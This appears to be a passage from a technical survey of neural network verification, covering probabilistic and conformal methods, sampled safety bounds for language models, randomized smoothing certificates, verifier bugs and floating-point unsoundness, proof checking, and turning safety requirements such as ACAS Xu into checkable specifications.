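A counterexample found by the method is conclusive, but the probability the method gives is only an estimate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, chose not to use the method because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees. The estimate is unbiased only under ideal conditions, including a margin that varies continuously across the samples. The ten-input network breaks this condition because its margin is exactly 1 at almost every point, which leaves step 2 with no samples closer to failure to select. The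 method could work if the tester replaced the margin with the number entering the ReLU, but that requires looking inside the network. Webb and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach may be unsuitable where an adversary chooses the inputs.

### Conformal verification

Conformal inference uses random samples to predict a range for a network's output. The tester draws m inputs from a chosen distribution over the region and scores each one, for example by the distance between its output and a typical output. The tester then uses the ℓ-th smallest score as a threshold.

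Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state the resulting guarantee with two probabilities. Coverage is the probability that a new input from the same distribution scores no higher than the threshold. Confidence is the probability that the m samples were good enough to give this coverage. For coverage above 1 − ε, the confidence is

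1 − F(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. If the threshold is the highest score, then ℓ = m and F(1 − ε) = (1 − ε)ᵐ, the same expression as in the 3/n rule. With 3,000 samples, the highest score therefore gives 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence. A lower threshold predicts a narrower range but needs more samples for the same guarantee.

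Hashemi and colleagues apply this to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Separate guarantees for each pixel would soon become useless as the number of pixels grows. If each of 10,000 guarantees may fail with probability 0.001, the probabilities add up to 10, which puts no limit on the chance that at least one fails. A single score for the whole output, such as its largest deviation at any pixel, needs only one guarantee. But the resulting range is a box with one dimension for every output, which can be very loose.

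To get a tighter range, they use a surrogate, a second network whose possible outputs they can enclose with certainty. They use conformal inference only to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, then enlarge the surrogate's output set by that bound. An earlier version trained a small ReLU network as the surrogate, but computing its output set took too much time or memory when many pixels could change. The new version collects sample outputs from the original network, encloses them in a convex set, and adds a final step that moves any output outside the set back into it. The resulting network is the surrogate, which needs no training and matches the original exactly whenever the original's output is inside the set.

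NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, offers this approach alongside its sound methods. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for networks too large for deterministic verification, such as those that segment lung X-rays. The time it takes depends on how long the network takes to run. It works with any architecture, but the guarantee applies only to inputs from the assumed distribution. NNV and its Python successor, n2v, included a conformal mode in their 2026 competition entries, but the competition's totals do not show how many of their verdicts, if any, came from it.

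### Bounds for language models

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each token at random from a distribution it computes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's answer to one fixed prompt is harmful. The method assumes a limit on the answer's length and a checker that labels text as harmful or harmless. If the checker labels the start of an answer harmful, every continuation must count as harmful too.

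Sampling answers gives a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a probability. If none of n answers is harmful, the lower end is 0 and the upper end, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n

The constant is 3.7 instead of 3 because the interval divides the 5% between its two ends.

Nazeri and colleagues improve the lower bound by searching the tree of possible answers. The probability of any branch is the product of its token probabilities. If three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.002 and 0.5 lead to a harmful answer, that branch alone contributes 0.00001. The total probability of the harmful branches found cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, so this lower bound needs no confidence level. The search favours branches whose internal activations resemble those of known harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the bound is weaker but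 still valid.

The table shows results when the models sample from their ten most likely tokens at temperature 1.0, which leaves the relative probabilities of those tokens unchanged. Each method could generate about 1,000 tokens in total.

| Request | Model | Sound lower bound | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for authorised peaceful use | Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.264 |
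| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.092 |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.102 |

For the first three requests, a crude test counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. An upper limit of 0.264 corresponds to only 12 clean answers, so Phi-4's true probability of giving a harmful answer could be anywhere between 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 0.264.

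The lower bounds refute any claim that these models never give a harmful answer to these prompts. A safety claim requires a low upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer, which still depends on sampling. Showing that this probability is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million answers to a single prompt, none of them harmful. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

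### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but its certificates cover every input in a region, including those an adversary might choose. It does this by replacing a base classifier f, which can be any classifier, with a smoothed classifier g. For each input, g returns the answer that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate.

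Suppose that f gives a certain answer with probability at least p on noisy copies of x, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives that answer at every point within an ℓ2 distance of less than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

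The proof asks how much a shift of the input could reduce the probability of the top answer. Moving x by a vector δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top answer with probability p at x, the one that loses most puts its other answers where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. This relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and after the shift its probability of giving the top answer is

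Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. In the example, a shift of 0.5 can lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.91, a shift of 1 can lower it to 0.63, and a shift of 1.16 can lower it to one half. At any shorter distance, the top answer keeps its majority whatever the base classifier is.

The theorem assumes nothing about f except p, so it applies to networks of any size or architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone.

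### What the samples cost

Computing p exactly is impractical for a neural network, so a program estimates it from noisy copies. If all n copies get the same answer, then with confidence 1 − α, p is at least α^(1/n). The 3/n rule comes from the same calculation. This bound limits the radius that a given number of samples can certify. With α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is 3.20σ for 10,000 samples, 3.81σ for 100,000 and 4.83σ for 10 million.

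The ten-input network shows how much the theorem adds to plain sampling. It classifies correctly wherever its alternating sum is below 9.01, so its boundary is flat, and Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing leaves such a classifier's answers unchanged. With σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies of the centre would almost certainly all pass, which would certify that no failure lies within 1.91 of the centre. The true distance to the nearest failure is 9.01/√10, or about 2.85. Without the theorem, the same results would only give an upper bound on the failure rate under that noise.

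Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With α = 0.001, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a set of 10,000 certificates could contain up to ten false ones on average.

In use, the classifier also has to take a vote over noisy copies of each input. With 100 copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%. Even within the certified radius, an adversary may be able to make the program abstain by finding an input with a nearly even vote.

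### Results on ImageNet

The base classifier must classify images accurately under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. More recent systems first clean the noisy image with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise, and then pass it to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser counts as part of the base classifier f.

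The table gives certified accuracy at four ℓ2 radii. A radius of 1.0 allows, for example, a change of 25 brightness steps out of 255 in each of 100 pixels. The three middle rows come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), and the last row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
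|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | – | 19% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Training against denoising errors | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The second row falls to 0% at radius 2.0 because no image can have a certified radius above 1.60 with 10,000 samples and σ = 0.5. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image.

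Sun and colleagues vary the noise level σ between images, and proved that the guarantee still holds as long as σ is constant throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed classifier selects σ and certifies a radius within which that selection stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the prediction, and the two certificates' chances of error add up. On ImageNet, the method certifies some images at radius 2.0, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies none, but at every radius in the table one of the fixed levels does better. On CIFAR-10, it increased certification time from 14 to 23 seconds per image.

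Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier on images where the denoiser has made especially harmful mistakes. Their figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The denoiser and classifier that Sun and colleagues used on ImageNet have 857 million parameters in total, more than six times as many as VGG-16. Smoothing lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the large BEiT classifier Sun and colleagues used has an accuracy of 88.6% without smoothing and 74.4% when smoothed with σ = 0.5.

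### Converting to ℓ∞

The farthest points of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre, where d is the number of input values. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 in the earlier example therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.003, or about three quarters of one brightness step.

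The loss is smaller on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and covering 8/255 takes 1.74. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison, the best smoothed classifier certifies 63.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, close to the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN certified at 2/255 on one of the 2026 benchmark networks. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.83%, far below the 35.49% that α,β-CROWN certified at 8/255. On small images, smoothing is therefore competitive for small ℓ∞ changes but much weaker for larger ones.

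### Which classifier the certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f can still fail inside the certified radius. Suppose f is right everywhere except in a tiny ball near x. Noisy copies of x almost never land in that ball, so p is close to 1 and the certified radius is large. At the centre of the ball, f is wrong, but g is still right because almost all noisy copies of that point land outside the ball.

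A team that relies on the certificate must therefore deploy the whole voting procedure, with the same σ and enough noisy copies for each answer. If it deploys f alone to save time, the certificate does not apply.

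## When a certificate is wrong

CROWN's soundness proof applies to an idealized calculation on an idealized network. In practice, a certificate can still be wrong because the verifier may contain bugs, its arithmetic rounds most results, and the deployed system may not compute the same function as the file the verifier read.

### Bugs in the verifier

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools.

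| Tool | Incorrect results | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU, a set of problems with known answers (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Classifiers of distorted digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Networks that generate road images (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
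| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so not all of these errors are false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples, and the results fit this explanation. Agate had 661 incorrect results on the sentence-classifier problems, 662 of which have counterexamples, and it delivered no valid counterexamples in the whole track. α,β-CROWN's one error was probably also an invalid counterexample, because no tool produced a valid counterexample for that problem, and without one the organisers have no basis for marking a proof as false. NeuralSAT's 94 errors may include false proofs.

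A verifier can also prove the wrong statement. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeuralSAT had 35 incorrect results, all because it misread the constraints in the property files. The file format then had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The version of the format released in 2026 has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

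### A perfect score in 2023

In the same competition, Marabou reported proofs of all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 79. Brix and colleagues trace a soundness problem in Marabou's results, discovered after the competition, to Gurobi, the commercial optimisation solver that Marabou relied on. Marabou had finished second overall with 594.1 points, but would have come fourth without the 100 points it received for this benchmark.

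Marabou does not appear in that year's list of incorrect results. As Zhou and colleagues explain, no participant could refute any property in this benchmark, so nothing contradicted Marabou's proofs. Many of the 200 properties may well be true, but Marabou's verdicts were not valid evidence that they are.

ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026 is just as hard to check. ACT took about one second per property, including properties that α,β-CROWN could not decide in 100 seconds.

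### Rounding in the verifier

Even a program without bugs can issue a false certificate if it ignores rounding. Suppose that a computer keeps four significant digits, and that a network with one input x between 0.6 and 1 has the margin

f(x) = x + 1000 − 1000 − 0.8

In exact arithmetic, f(x) equals x − 0.8, which is −0.2 at x = 0.6, so the property f(x) > 0 is false. A verifier that computes the lower bound from left to right first gets 0.6 + 1000 = 1000.6, which it rounds to 1001. Subtracting 1000 leaves 1, and subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.2. The bound is positive, so the verifier reports the property as proved.

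Real computers keep more digits, about seven in the usual 32-bit format, so rounding a number near 10 changes it by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Errors of this size usually matter only when the margin is close to zero or when large numbers cancel, as they do here. But Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed efficient ways to search for such cases and found some that showed two verifiers to be unsound.

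Verifiers that rely on an optimisation solver are also subject to its numerical errors. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network designed to trigger such errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, ran this attack on a range of verifiers. It fooled three that use optimisation, including Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify, but not the 64-bit version of β-CROWN or DeepPoly, which rely on bound propagation.

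### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁴ and the lowest margin in a region is 0.00005. The property f(x) > 0 is true, and a sound verifier may prove it. Another tool could have submitted the input with that margin as a counterexample, and both answers could have counted as correct.

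The 2026 rules removed this contradiction. The input must lie in the specified region exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a processor instead of a GPU. The outcome depends on the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
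- If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points, but it does not count against a tool that reported a proof.
- Otherwise the counterexample is incorrect.

In the example, the input with margin 0.00005 would earn points without discrediting the proof. But the reference run also rounds, so its result for an input very close to the boundary may differ from the exact result. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise that makes such results reproducible but does not determine which answer is mathematically correct.

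### The network that actually runs

A verifier normally analyses the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network also rounds, and its results can depend on the order of operations. In the four-digit example, a program that works from left to right gets a margin of 0.2 at x = 0.6. One that subtracts 0.8 first gets −0.2, then 999.8, and ends with a margin of −0.2. On a GPU, the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes together.

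Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Adding 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³ gives 512, which is the exact answer. If 2⁵³ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0. The researchers built sums like this into an MNIST classifier and used the result to switch it between normal behavior, with 98.11% accuracy, and wrong answers, with 0.11% accuracy.

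They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. They ran the networks that depend on the order of addition in eight environments, which varied the library, the hardware and the number of images processed at once.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Environments in which it occurred | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (32-bit or 64-bit) different from the verifier's | all with that precision | 10 of 10 |
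| Order of addition, easiest version to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version (the sum above) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easiest version, accuracy in PyTorch on a GPU was 98.11% when images were processed ten at a time and 0.11% when they were processed one at a time. The harder version is more troubling because β-CROWN and three other verifiers certified a network that failed almost completely in one of the environments. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would also wrongly certify the network, because the deployed network does not use it.

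An attacker chose these weights, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary networks have this problem. Other differences between the verified file and the deployed system can arise without an attacker. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, changes the function the network computes. The three-neuron network has output weights of 1, 1 and −2. Rounding them to the nearest multiple of 0.7 gives 0.7, 0.7 and −2.1, and the margin at (1, 0) falls from 0.5 to −0.2. Typical 8-bit quantisation would use steps of about 0.016 here, which could change the margin by at most 0.04, so the property would still hold. In a large network, many small changes can add up, so the safest course is to verify the quantised network.

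Preprocessing can also change what a certificate covers. Many image classifiers divide pixel values by their standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a change of 2/255 in a pixel becomes 10/255 at the network's input. An engineer who applies a radius of 2/255 to the normalized input gets a valid certificate, but for only one fifth of the intended radius.

### Outward rounding and safety margins

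The standard protection against rounding errors in the verifier is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the four-digit example, 1000.6 then becomes 1000, and the final bound is −0.8, which is valid but loose. If x ranged from 0.9 to 1, the property would be true, with a minimum of 0.1, but the bound would still be −0.8.

PyRAT offers this floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. Its developers chose a machine without a GPU in 2025 and one with a GPU in 2026, so some of its 2026 proofs may lack this protection. Outward rounding guarantees only that the bounds enclose the exact output. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds also enclose the deployed system's output if that system always performs operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. A team can therefore get this guarantee by fixing every detail of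 the deployed calculation, but this may rule out the fastest hardware settings. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit.

A safety margin works without a fixed order. The verifier requires the margin to exceed some positive δ instead of 0, where δ is at least the largest possible difference between the exact and the deployed output. Numerical analysis supplies a limit for a sum of n numbers added in any order. The rounding error is at most about

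n × u × (sum of their absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the 32-bit limit is about 0.006. For the sum of 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, the 64-bit limit is about 1,028, so a verifier that used it would have to allow for a result of 0. A fixed δ of 10⁻⁴ would have missed the switch.

These limits grow from layer to layer, and a large δ leaves more true properties unproved. Jia and Rinard warned in 2020 that users wanting sound results had few choices, especially with accelerated hardware. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

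### Known answers and second opinions

Outward rounding does not protect against bugs in the code, but running the verifier on problems with known answers can reveal them. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 random logical formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of which have a solution. Its designer turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer, much as in the NP-completeness proof, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave the correct answer for all 100.

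Passing such a test is little evidence that a verifier correctly handles features the test doesn't use. NeuralSAT made no errors on SAT ReLU but had eight incorrect results on SoundnessBench, whose networks include convolutional layers. A verifier can also check for bugs while it runs. ACT compares its bounds with the network's outputs for sampled inputs, and any output outside the bounds reveals a bug. This check misses invalid bounds that happen to contain all the sampled outputs.

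A second verifier offers more protection if it doesn't share the faulty code. SuperSimple, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN all use auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, so the average-pooling bug in that library could have caused them to agree on a false proof. Several tools also depend on Gurobi. PyRAT would be a better check on α,β-CROWN than SuperSimple, but it proves fewer properties and may be unable to confirm the hardest ones.

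### Proofs that a small program can check

Users don't have to trust a verifier if it writes out a proof that another program checks. Only the checker then has to be correct, and it can be much simpler than a verifier built for speed, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes proofs of this kind, based on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with non-negative multipliers gives an obvious contradiction. Once the verifier has searched for and found the multipliers, the checker can confirm the contradiction using only multiplication and addition.

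The three-neuron network has a very short proof. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the first two neurons, and suppose that some input has f(x) ≤ 0. If x₁ ≥ 0, the third neuron outputs x₁, so the following must hold:

- y₁ + y₂ − 2x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 0
- x₁ + x₂ − y₁ ≤ 0
- x₁ − x₂ − y₂ ≤ 0

Adding the three inequalities gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible. If x₁ ≤ 0, the third neuron outputs 0, and the inequalities are y₁ + y₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0, −y₁ ≤ 0 and −y₂ ≤ 0. Their sum is again 0.5 ≤ 0. The proof consists of one split and two lists of multipliers, all equal to 1. It can still hold if the multipliers are slightly wrong. If the second multiplier in the first case were 0.999, the left side of the sum would still be at least 0.498.

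A larger proof is a tree with one branching point for every split and a contradiction at the end of every branch. It also contains proofs of any tighter bounds that the verifier derived. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such proofs to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They found that some proofs contained errors, probably because of numerical instability, although Marabou's verdicts were correct. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect it too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a separate checker, written in a language that lets developers prove the checker correct.

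The main drawback of proofs is their size. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. A proof of the quadrotor result, which took α,β-CROWN 1.5 billion subproblems, would need 1.5 terabytes at one kilobyte per subproblem. Marabou's proofs also support only some of its features and leave out preprocessing, so an error there would go unchecked. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a perfect proof would cover only the network in the file, not rounding or other changes in the deployed system.

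### A doubtful certificate against a failed attack

Despite these problems, a certificate is usually much stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench allows a direct comparison because it contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard attacks. Of its 60 properties, 14 are true according to several verifiers, 45 have known counterexamples, and one remains undecided. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples for any of the 45 false properties, so its failure did not help distinguish true properties from false ones. SuperSimple's bounds proved 11 of the 14 true properties and none of the 45 false ones.

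Even an unreliable verifier can be informative. If all eight of NeuralSAT's errors on this benchmark were false proofs, 14 of its 22 proofs (64%) would be correct. Only 24% of the decided properties are true, so a proof would still make a property far more likely to hold.

Certificates from one tool can all fail for the same reason. A single fault undermined all 200 of Marabou's proofs in 2023, so they were not separate pieces of evidence. Before relying on a large set of certificates, a team should check a sample with an unrelated verifier, especially if the tool has proved much more than its competitors.

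Testing has a clear advantage when the deployed system differs from the verified file, because an attack run on the deployed system includes its rounding, quantisation and preprocessing. Szász and colleagues' altered networks had an accuracy of 0.11% in the environments where they failed, so a handful of ordinary test images would have exposed them there. Such images would not have exposed the network with the hardest switch, which behaved normally in all eight environments. If an untrusted party supplied the weights, neither a certificate that ignores rounding nor a clean test is enough, because that party may have designed the network to pass both.

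## Writing a safety requirement that a verifier can check

Safety requirements usually start as sentences in ordinary language. Engineers have to translate them into input regions and output conditions, and the verifier does not check the translation.

### ACAS Xu: from a sentence to inequalities

The best-known example is the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Researchers test verifiers on 45 small networks that choose its turn advisories. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance ρ in feet to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds in feet per second. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (y₁) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right (y₂ to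 y₅). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex*. The third is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The table shows how they expressed this property.

| Part of the requirement | Inequality |
|---|---|
| "directly ahead" | −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 |
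| "moving towards the aircraft" | 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ 3.14 |
| distance (not in the sentence) | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 |
| own speed (not in the sentence) | 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 |
| intruder's speed (not in the sentence) | 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 |
| "not 'clear of conflict'" | y₁ > min(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) |

The formula is much narrower than the sentence. Two aircraft flying head-on at these speeds cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, so a proof applies only to the last moment of an encounter and does not show that the network gave a warning in time. The heading ψ runs from −3.14 to 3.14, and values near either end mean a nearly head-on course. The region includes only the positive end, so it omits the mirror image of every encounter it covers. The output condition also accepts a turn in either direction, even one into the intruder's path.

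Robustness requires a classifier's correct class to outscore every other class, but this requirement is met if at least one of the four turns scores lower than "clear of conflict". Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN handles such an "or" condition by bounding all four score differences at once and discarding a subproblem as soon as one bound is above 0. Different turns may have the lower score in different parts of the region, so the verifier may have to split the region even if its bounds are exact.

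The requirement also includes which networks it applies to. Katz and colleagues excluded three networks when they checked this property. Those networks handle situations where the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right answer. Later work, including the verification competition, checks the property on all 45 networks. A counterexample on one of the three could mean that the requirement is too broad rather than that the network is unsafe.

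The competition checks the first four properties on every network and the other six on one network each, for 186 problems in total. When Katz and colleagues first ran them, some runs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, showing that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. Even SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, solved 92.

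### A sequence of advisories

An encounter depends on a series of advisories and on how the pilot follows them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that covers both, from a yearly competition for systems with neural network controllers. Nine small networks issue a climb or descent advisory every second. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, descending at one of four speeds. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses from those the advisory allows.

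Most of the tools could not cover every choice the pilot might make, so they used one of two fixed rules. The pilot either always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the requirement holds under both rules. At 22.5 feet per second, it holds under the first but fails under the second. A proof under the second rule does not cover every sequence of accelerations, because the choice that looks worst now may not lead to the worst outcome later.

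At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, the tools refuted the requirement under both rules because no network could have met it. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upwards at g/3, the most that any advisory allows. It is 108.9 feet above the intruder after one second and 99.5 feet after two, which violates the requirement. At 28.5 feet per second, it would get even closer. The formula is also stricter than preventing a collision requires. It considers only vertical distance, although the aircraft start 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally.

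### Proving that a controller is stable

A controller should often bring a system to a target state and keep it there. Engineers can prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If x is the current state and g(x) is the next one, the decrease condition is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. The value of V then shrinks by at least the factor 1 − κ at each step, so the state approaches the target. With κ = 0.05, less than 1% of the original value remains after 100 steps.

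A one-dimensional example shows how a verifier can check this. Suppose that a state x grows by half at every step unless the controller acts, and that the controller subtracts x but can never push by more than 1:

g(x) = 1.5x − clip(x), where clip(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

The function clip limits x to the range from −1 to 1. When x is above 1, the next state is 1.5x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 2. The controller therefore succeeds from any starting state between −2 and 2 and fails from any other. The natural Lyapunov function is V(x) = |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

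The decrease condition fails on a large box such as [−3, 3], since a state of 3 moves to 3.5. Li and colleagues solve this by requiring the condition only where V is below some level ρ. For every x in a box B, the verifier has to prove that

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B

A system that starts in B with V below ρ stays in B with V below ρ, so the condition continues to apply. These states belong to the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system reaches the target. In the example, ρ = 1.8 and κ = 0.05 work.

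To check the decrease condition, a programmer joins the controller, the dynamics and the Lyapunov function into one computation graph whose output is

F(x) = 0.95·V(x) − V(g(x))

The verifier treats F like any other margin. Joining the parts in one graph matters because both terms of F depend on the same x. For x between 1 and 1.8, V(x) lies between 1 and 1.8 and V(g(x)) between 0.5 and 1.7. Treating these ranges as independent gives a lower bound on F of 0.95 − 1.7 = −0.75. On the joint graph, the terms combine to 1 − 0.55x, which is at least 0.01 over this range.

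At the target, V(x) and V(g(x)) are both 0, so no verifier can prove that F is strictly positive there. Li and colleagues either allow a tiny violation, 10⁻⁶ in one of their examples, or leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the check. In the second case, the proof shows that the system enters this neighbourhood and stays there, but not that it reaches the exact target.

The systems verified this way have few state variables. The competition's quadrotor stability benchmark has six. Its cersyve benchmark covers control tasks with two to six and tests whether a system that starts in a safe set can ever leave it. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 cersyve problems, and the property holds in half of them. Training also affects verification time. Li and colleagues report that, for a two-dimensional quadrotor, a controller trained with certified bounds was five times as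 fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

### Following a system through time

Some requirements concern a limited period, such as avoiding a collision during the next five seconds. Reachability analysis starts with the set of possible initial states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

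Errors can grow quickly because each step starts from the previous enclosure. Suppose the true motion rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool always encloses the result in an upright box. Each box is √2 times as wide as the one before. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not grown. Tools reduce this growth by using more flexible shapes than boxes or by splitting the initial set.

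Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks in 2026. The table gives the verification times of three tools on some of them.

| System | State variables | Period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
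| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

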